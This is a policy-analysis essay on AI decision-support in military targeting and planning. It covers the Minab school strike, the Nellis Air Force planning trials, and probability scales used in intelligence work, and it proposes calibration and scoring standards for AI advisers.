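Several critics doubt that people can supervise targeting at this speed. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that Western militaries must redesign their present form of oversight. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

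Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, which 21 people could do in one eight-hour shift, so the pace alone does not rule out a proper review. Whether they could do it well depends on whether they have newer or independent evidence to compare with the system's, and whether the headquarters has kept enough reviewers.

Summers also points out that target selection leaves out the question of whether the force should strike a target. In British practice, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser says whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike on a correctly identified target can still turn an ally or a local population against the campaign.

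The Iran war shows why the output of targeting systems should not be treated as success. Nine months after the war began, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that no conclusive victory was in sight. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein told O'Connor that the targeting systems produce as many valuable targets as possible but do not assess whether more strikes lead to victory. In his view, leaders had confused producing targets with winning. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what it was programmed to do.

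### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

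The fullest account of the cause comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises its findings that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. The headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has not published the review or blamed AI in a statement. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, says the basic problem was that the military had not updated its record of the site after the site changed.

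| Question | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the United States fire the missiles? | The UN mission and Bloomberg's sources say so. President Trump blamed Iran before the inquiry was finished. |
| Was the intelligence out of date? | Officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that it was. |
| Did Maven recommend the site? | Bloomberg reported that it did. |
| Did a person make the final decision? | David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes so. |
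| Did AI make the mistake more likely? | Unresolved. |

Petraeus's belief is plausible, but the staff may still have relied too much on Maven. It would be more useful to know what the person who approved the strike checked. An analyst working only from the same outdated record could have made the same mistake without AI. But the AI made the strike more likely if it replaced hours of human work in which somebody would have compared the record with a recent photograph.

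Showing a percentage beside the target would probably not have prevented the strike, because a system could correctly report a 95% match between a building and its database entry even if the entry was years old. An officer would have learned more from a rating of analytic confidence or the date of the latest image.

According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The article also reports that the US military had not officially accepted responsibility for the strike. A second AI system could catch errors like the one at Minab if it uses newer images, but it will tend to produce the same result as the first system if both use the same records.

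### Whether commanders saw probabilities

These accounts of the Iran war describe lists of targets ranked by priority. None shows that Maven or Claude gave commanders a probability that a target was correctly identified or that an operation would succeed. Secret displays may contain such figures, but without access to them, outsiders cannot check how well calibrated the AI advice was in the largest campaign to have used it.

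If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender's rating in Gaza was at least meant to express a likelihood, but nobody has published a comparison of the ratings with the truth. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, says the military probably has a threshold for strikes. It adds that analysts and commanders must understand how a model arrived at its figure, and should confirm an identification from other sources unless the certainty is close to 100%.

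The Jerusalem Post mentions Israeli software that estimates, partly from drone footage, how many civilians a bombing raid might harm, rather than how likely the raid is to succeed. An army could, with some difficulty, count the casualties afterwards and check whether these estimates tend to be too low.

### The Air Force trials at Nellis

Trials of AI planners more closely resemble a commander's choice between courses of action. In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI planning tools against human planners in a two-week exercise at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes the results.

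| | AI tool | Human planners |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Less than a minute | About 19 minutes |
| Plans rated viable and tactically valid | 97% | 48% |

The large gap probably reflects a real strength, since a program can check every aircraft's fuel against every leg of a route without tiring, and people working in a hurry forget things. But the tool's vendor had already standardised the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated written material into a form the software could use. The time in the table excludes that preparation, which a headquarters under attack might be unable to do.

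Richards and Arrington's summary of the result omits the number of plans and who rated them. If the tool produced 33 plans, one failure would lower its score from 100% to 97%. Raters who know which plans came from the tool may also score them more generously or more harshly. And if several vendors took part and 97% was the best score among them, the optimizer's curse would apply to choosing a vendor as it does to choosing a plan.

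An earlier Air Force experiment had less favorable results. In September 2025 a US Space Force general said that AI had generated courses of action much faster than people in the experiment, but that not all of them were completely viable. The later score may reflect rapid improvement, better data preparation or an easier problem. Only repeating the same problems under the same conditions could distinguish between these explanations.

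In this trial, "viable" meant roughly that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces, which is a much lower standard than being likely to succeed. A plan to cross a river is viable if there are enough boats, the boats can reach the bank, and the troops can cross before dawn. It may still have only a 30% chance of success because the enemy has machine guns on the far side.

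Suppose 97% of an adviser's plans are viable, viable plans succeed 40% of the time, and the others always fail. A plan picked at random has a 39% chance of success. A commander who read "97%" as the odds of winning would overestimate them by 58 percentage points. The viability rating also cannot help the commander choose between plans, because almost all of them are viable.

One of the operators at Nellis called the machine's output an "80 percent solution", meaning a good draft that experienced planners still had to finish. This percentage, too, could be mistaken for a chance of success. The human plans were also drafts, so their low score may be less alarming than it looks, because a staff would normally catch a fuel shortage before a plan reached the commander. An AI tool that only checked human drafts for such mistakes might provide much of the benefit.

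The Pentagon is already moving from trials to use. Richards and Arrington report that in June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds based on what it finds, while people still select the targets. They propose a more cautious step, using one headquarters as a test bed for a smaller staff supported by AI. Such a test could also record how the chosen plans fared against a live opponent in exercises. No published result from Nellis includes this.

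### Which cases become public

Most public information about these systems comes from interested parties. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to the failure of the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence. The British board accepted that the transponder had failed, but counted it as one of eight contributory factors, most of which concerned Patriot or how its crews worked.

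Claims about civilian harm also conflict. The Israeli military told the Washington Post that its AI tools had reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate, according to Ynetnews. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early American use of Maven in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found more civilian harm after Maven's introduction and no evidence that it had reduced any. Neither claim isolates the effect of AI, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time as the software.

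First accounts are particularly unreliable. Crowe first said the Iranian airliner was diving outside its normal corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the inquiry found it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying more slowly. That correction took weeks. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, says the military took more than 20 months to release its report on the Navy pilot whom Patriot crews killed. The Defense Science Board's full study of Patriot remains classified. The public account of Minab may therefore change.

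Inquiries also follow disasters, which distorts the picture of how people use machines.

| | Crew acts on the system's output | Crew acts against it or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Seldom investigated | Investigated if people die, as with *Vincennes* |
| System is wrong | Investigated if people die, as with the Tornado | Seldom investigated |

Correct decisions to hold fire prompted no board of inquiry, whether a battery ignored a false alarm in 2003 or a crew saw on its console that an aircraft was climbing. The Defense Science Board's figures are valuable because they include Patriot's nine engagements of real missiles as well as its errors, but they do not show how often crews correctly overruled the system. An armed force could find out by logging every alert, the crew's response and what the object turned out to be. Aegis was already recording its own data and the crew's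 button presses in 1988.

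## Standards for calibration and for reporting uncertainty

Logging every alert, response and result would give an armed force a record of how its advisory AI systems performed, but someone would still have to set a standard for judging that record. Intelligence agencies have rules for stating probabilities and rating the evidence behind them. Governments and alliances also have rules for military AI, but none of the main public ones includes a test of calibration.

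### Three scales for the same odds

The US rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI has since amended the directive's provisions on training and on complaints about bias, and still lists it in *Intelligence Community Directives*. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The NATO scale in the table comes from a ratification draft of NATO's *AJP-2.1*, the alliance's manual of intelligence procedures. A commercial catalogue lists the June 2016 edition, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016), as inactive, so a newer edition may use different bands.

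| United States | United Kingdom | NATO draft |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, up to 5% | Highly unlikely, under 10% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | (no separate band) |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to just under 50% | Even chance, 40–60% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% | Likely, 60–90% |
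| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | (no separate band) |
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% or more | Highly likely, over 90% |

Allies who each use their own scale correctly can still mislead one another. An estimate of 82% is "very likely" on the US scale, "highly likely" on the British scale and only "likely" on the draft NATO scale. A British officer who reads "highly likely" in a NATO report will take it to mean 80–90%, although its author meant more than 90%. Some NATO bands are also too wide to settle a decision. A commander who needs an 80% chance of success can't tell from "likely" whether a plan offers it.

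The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. This argument is weaker for an AI adviser because its output is usually already a number. Turning 82% into "highly likely" would hide the false precision without removing it.

An experienced analyst writing in The Cipher Brief complains that the US scale asks people to make distinctions that are too fine, in five-point steps, and recalls that very few of the thousands of assessments the writer had worked on used it. Only the bands at the two ends are that narrow, and the others span 10 to 25 points. The lack of use is a more serious problem, because a scale that analysts ignore won't make their reports clearer.

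### Keeping likelihood apart from evidence

All three systems separate the likelihood of an event from the quality of the evidence. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A reader could take "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is almost certain.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it. The NATO draft uses the same three levels. It also has staff grade incoming reports from A to F for the reliability of the source and from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the content. A "B2" report comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

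The US rules came after the failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

An AI adviser could accidentally blur the distinction between likelihood and confidence in the evidence. Engineers often call a classifier's probability its "confidence", so "confidence: 82%" on a screen would mean a likelihood to the developer and a rating of the evidence to an intelligence officer. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a British study of how senior decision-makers use such material, recommends official guidance with standard terms. It found that the decision-makers' technical knowledge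 varied greatly, and that they trusted AI-based findings more when these were supported by a source they could interpret without AI.

None of these rules requires anyone to score the probabilities against outcomes. US agencies must review their reports against nine standards of good practice, but a report can explain its uncertainty well even if the events it calls "very likely" happen only half the time. ODNI does ask for accurate judgments, and notes that clear wording lets readers assess accuracy later. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) states that a judgment should contain a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe. Somebody could score forecasts written this way, as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian ones.

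### What the rules for military AI require

The best-known US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not cover a planning tool that only estimates a plan's chance of success, because such a tool is not a weapon. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions, because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

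President Trump had already ordered a new version in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), with a deadline in early September. The memorandum replaced the 2024 memorandum on national security AI. It also set an early October deadline for standard AI testing methods, some of which may be secret, and ordered a curriculum to teach staff what AI systems can and cannot do.

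The White House requires AI systems to be reliable, and defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This covers calibration only if the system's requirements include it. If they specify only a plan and a percentage within a minute, an adviser that gives a 90% chance of success to operations that succeed 60% of the time will meet them. The term can also confuse readers of the forecasting literature, where "reliability" is the calibration part of the Brier score.

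So far, the Pentagon has chosen to measure speed. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, set out an AI strategy in January. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy describes speed as a decisive factor and requires monthly reports on how quickly its leading projects reach users. The strategy also addresses testing. AFACPO's *January 9 Memoranda Set New Direction for Innovation, Data, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions continuous test and evaluation alongside rapid model updates.

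Congress has asked for a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The framework is due in June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems are due in January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Congress set no performance thresholds. It defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, so a planning tool that serves a few headquarters could go unassessed even if it influences the largest operations.

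The main British text is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in November 2024. It turns the ministry's ethical principles, which include reliability, into duties for the people who develop and use AI. NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. They call for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed, contains similar language. The declaration is not legally binding, but states that endorse it also agree to train users to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

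These texts ask for reliability, testing and training, and leave the measure of success to whoever runs each project. A calibration test is hard to write because even a perfectly calibrated adviser can fail it by chance. Suppose an adviser must make 200 forecasts, 40 each at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and fails if the share that come true in any group is more than ten percentage points from the stated figure. A perfectly calibrated adviser would fail more than a third of the time. The test therefore needs wider limits or more forecasts.

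### How weather services keep score

When the US National Weather Service forecasts a 30% chance of rain, it means there is a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch will fall at a given point during a stated period, often twelve hours. A rain gauge shows whether that much fell. The record includes the probability, the place, the time of issue and the period covered, so analysts can later check calibration and whether forecasts made further ahead are less accurate.

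They also compare the forecaster with someone who always states the local base rate:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score)/(base rate's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, and one who does no better than the base rate has a score of 0. In the opening example of ten operations, the adviser that gave 80% to promising operations and 40% to doubtful ones would score 0.17, and the adviser that gave 90% to everything would score −0.38. Weather centres publish such scores, so outsiders can compare centres and see whether each is improving.

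The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has a problem similar to the one with simulated battles. It runs its model about fifty times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs with rain gives a raw probability. These raw probabilities tend to be overconfident because every run shares the model's errors. The centre therefore also runs the current model on dates from the past twenty years, for which the weather is known, and forecasters use the results to correct new probabilities.

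An army could copy most of a weather service's routine for checking forecasts. It could define the event, record the forecast, have someone other than the forecaster determine the outcome, and compare the forecast's score with the score from always predicting the base rate. Secrecy would prevent it from publishing the scores, but auditors and analysts with security clearances could still see them. However, the army would have far fewer cases than a weather service, and an enemy could react to the forecast.

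### What a standard for AI advisers would specify

Several authors have proposed parts of such a standard. CSET recommends that commanders set when, where and in what context staffs may use a decision-support system, and that units undergo regular certification, share performance data with analysts and document incidents. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls for written records of a commander's reasoning. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure.

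The items in the right-hand column of the table go beyond these proposals and the official rules. They are inferences from the research on forecasting and machine advice.

| Requirement | Closest existing text | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Defined event and deadline | US and UK intelligence standards | Use for AI win probabilities |
| Number with a range | Bands in all three intelligence scales | The range |
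| Evidence quality shown separately | All three intelligence systems | Use for AI win probabilities |
| Base rate and record on similar cases | CSET, on sharing performance data | Showing both to the commander |
| Refusal outside the tested range | CSET, on limits to use | Software that withholds the figure |
| Correction for choosing the best plan | None | The whole requirement |
| User's own estimate recorded first | Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, on records of reasoning | A number, before the advice |
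| Independent scoring of logged forecasts | Mackiewicz, on review boards | Scoring successes as well as failures |
| Retesting after each update | CSET, on regular certification | Running each new version on stored cases |

A forecast needs a specific event and a deadline, because nobody can score a forecast that "the crossing will go well". The commander and staff have to agree on the event before they see a figure, which takes time and may expose a disagreement about the aim. The main objection is that a fixed definition can miss what matters. A company might lose the far bank on the second day but still delay the enemy long enough for the main attack to succeed elsewhere. Recording two events, such as reaching the bank and holding it, only partly solves this problem.

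The range reported with a probability estimate should show how far the estimate moves when the staff changes its doubtful assumptions, not the margin of error from repeated runs. Extra runs take little effort, but officers have to decide which assumptions are doubtful and how far to vary them. Critics can fairly object that the ends of the range are also guesses, and that a commander who wants to attack may look only at the upper end.

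With a separate rating of the evidence, the commander can judge whether waiting for more information might help. An analyst has to produce the rating, since the data that reach the software may not show that a report came from a single prisoner. Readers may still mentally lower an 82% estimate because the evidence is poor. The true figure could just as well be higher, so the entry should also state what information is missing and how to get it.

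The base rate shows whether a figure is unusual, and the system's record shows whether similar figures have come true. To supply them, units would have to pool their exercise results, which they may resist because those results also show how well they performed. No past case is quite like the next one, so whoever selects the "similar" cases can make the record look good. Fixing the selection rule before anyone calculates a score would help. The display should also give counts, such as "14 of 20", because the reader can't tell from "70%" alone that the sample is small.

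An AI adviser should withhold its probability estimate when the operation lies outside the conditions in which it was tested. Hartley's battle model gave a warning of this kind in 1991. Developers would have to record those conditions, such as river widths and force sizes. Commanders would then have to decide without the estimate in unfamiliar situations, when they may want it most. Withholding also works only for differences that the software can measure, so it would happen in a flood but might not when the enemy uses a new tactic.

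Correcting for the optimizer's curse, which arises from choosing the best of many plans, requires the staff to keep the probability estimate for every plan, not just the chosen one. The main objection is that a staff with few comparable cases can make only a rough correction.

Officers can be asked for their own estimates before they see the adviser's. This takes a minute or two and shows whether the adviser has changed anyone's mind. But officers who have committed to an answer may be slower to accept good advice. They may also give overly cautious estimates because they fear that the record will harm their careers. An army could reduce that fear by using the scores only for feedback, at least until it knows what scores are normal.

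Independent scoring matters because developers want to sell their systems and commanders want to defend their decisions. The scorers would need security clearances, access to exercises, and every forecast, including those for operations that went well. If a calibrated system gives each of fifty plans an 80% chance of success, about ten will fail. A board that investigated only those ten would see a system that seemed wrong every time. The most serious objection is security, since an enemy who obtained a complete log would learn exactly where the system was weak.

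Retesting a model after each update prevents staff from judging the new version by the old one's record. They can run the new version on stored cases with known results, as the European weather centre does, so that it has a record before it enters use. The stored cases must stay out of the training data. Retesting delays each update, which conflicts with the Pentagon's wish to have the newest models as soon as possible.

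### The river crossing on two displays

Suppose a staff is considering the crossing at the northern ford from the opening section. The first version of the display says:

82%

A commander who needs an 80% chance would probably attack. The second version applies the requirements above, with invented figures.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The company reaches the far bank by 06:00 and holds it for 48 hours |
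| Chance of success | 71% (range 65–75%) |
| Main assumption | An 84% chance that the enemy defends the bridge, not the ford |
| Evidence | Low: one prisoner's report, two days old. A patrol could check the ford tonight |
| Base rate | 60% of comparable crossings succeeded |
| System's record | 14 successes in 20 exercises with forecasts of 75–90% |
| Tested range | Inside. No figure if the current exceeds 1.5 metres a second or enemy drones are active |
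| Selection | Highest of 12 plans; uncorrected figure 82% |
| Staff's own estimate | 65%, recorded before the adviser's figure appeared |
| Software | Current version retested on 150 stored cases |

Using the earlier chances of 90% if the enemy defends the bridge and 40% if it defends the ford, the uncorrected figure is 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.4, or 82%. The staff assumes that true chances vary between plans about as much as the adviser's errors do. The correction therefore moves the figure halfway to the 60% base rate, to 71%.

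The range depends on the intelligence estimate. If the bridge defence is 60% likely, the uncorrected figure is 70% and the corrected one 65%. If the bridge defence is certain, the figures rise to 90% and 75%.

The system's record of 14 successes in 20 exercises, or 70%, is consistent with the corrected estimate of 71%. With only 20 exercises, though, the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 48% and 85%. The staff should not use this record to lower the 71% again, because the record already reflects the bias that the correction removes.

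With an 80% threshold, the commander who would have attacked on the first display should now hold, because even the top of the range is below the threshold. A patrol would not change that decision. If holding has serious drawbacks and the threshold is only 60%, attacking makes sense on either display, but the patrol becomes useful, because finding enemy troops at the ford would cut the uncorrected figure to 40% and the commander could call off the crossing.

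Ten lines are too many for a commander with a minute to decide. The commander's screen could show the event, the corrected chance, the main assumption and the evidence, while the staff handle the rest. It should probably omit the 82%, since Li and colleagues found that warning people about an AI's overconfidence made them distrust its answers as well. Nobody has tested such a display on commanders, and it might slow them down without improving their choices.

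### When the output concerns the future

C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) that calibration, validation and similar indicators help least when AI produces plans, predictions or judgments of enemy intent. Nobody can know in advance whether these are right, and people may still disagree afterwards, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a spurious correlation can succeed. Pfaff accepts the indicators for systems that describe the present, since an operator can in principle check whether a vehicle identified as a tank was one and have the system retrained if it was not.

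Pfaff borrows a distinction from John Kay, the critic of Obama's "50-50", and Mervyn King. Puzzles have a right answer that more data can bring closer, but mysteries have no objectively correct solution. For mysteries, Pfaff would ask how well the whole team of people and machines fits its surroundings:

- whether it detects and presents the relevant information;
- whether it produces plausible explanations that people can act on;
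- whether feedback leads it to revise its picture and improve.

He compares commanders to predators, which need to catch enough prey to survive, not all of it.

This objection is partly right, since one result provides little evidence about a plan and rejected plans never produce a result. But a forecast can still be scored once the outcome is known. Brier devised his score for forecasts of tomorrow's weather. Whether a company holds a riverbank for 48 hours can be checked two days later, provided the staff defined the event. Enemy intent is harder to check, because an opponent may never reveal what he meant to do, but a staff can still forecast his visible actions, such as moving his reserve before noon.

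Pfaff's alternative also needs measurement. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, so plausibility alone is a weak test of an explanation. Someone has to compare what the team expected with what happened to find out whether feedback is improving the team's picture of the enemy. Scored forecasts are one way to do that, and they could support his approach instead of competing with it.

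One way to address the shortage of cases is to score many small forecasts. For the crossing, the adviser might estimate the chance that the first raft lands by 04:30, that the current stays below a certain speed, or that enemy guns open fire within ten minutes. With twenty such forecasts for each monthly operation, a headquarters would collect 240 results a year instead of 12. These results would not be independent, because a late start affects many of them at once. If the correlation between forecasts for the same operation were 0.2, the 240 would carry about as much information as 50 independent ones.

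An adviser that scores well on small questions can still give a bad probability for the whole operation. Suppose a crossing has four stages and the adviser correctly gives each a 90% chance of success. If the stages succeed or fail independently, the crossing has a 66% chance. If one shared cause, such as surprise, decides all four together, the chance is 90%. Scoring the small forecasts can reveal a bad adviser quickly, but it does not test whether the adviser combines them correctly.

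### Using AI to challenge plans

The other reply is to have the AI look for weaknesses instead of asking it for a win probability. The NATO draft describes two ways for people to do this. In devil's advocacy, analysts try to disprove an assessment using the same information that supported it. In red teaming, a separate group works on the problem from another point of view, usually the enemy's. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend teaching officers to make a habit of such challenges.

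An AI challenger might point out that the plan needs six rafts but the engineers have five, or that the ford is within range of guns that the last photograph did not cover. An officer can check both claims before the attack. Both are useful whether or not the AI's percentages are calibrated, so this role suits a system with no record on similar operations.

Asking an AI to list objections to a plan instead of giving a probability has drawbacks. Checking thirty objections for ten minutes each would take five hours, and most might be trivial. An AI told to find faults will also find them in good plans, so a long list does not mean that a plan is bad. Turning the list into a probability would bring back the problem that the approach was meant to avoid. A staff may also relax when the AI finds nothing, even if it has missed the main danger.

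An AI that looks for flaws in plans is easier to test than one that forecasts whether they will succeed, because the test doesn't require the outcomes of real battles. Instructors could hide ten flaws in a set of exercise plans and count how many the AI finds, how many false alarms it raises, and how many flaws officers find with and without its help. If officers working alone find four of the ten and officers with the AI find seven, a headquarters has a reason to use it. The commander still has to judge whether the corrected plan has a good enough chance of success.
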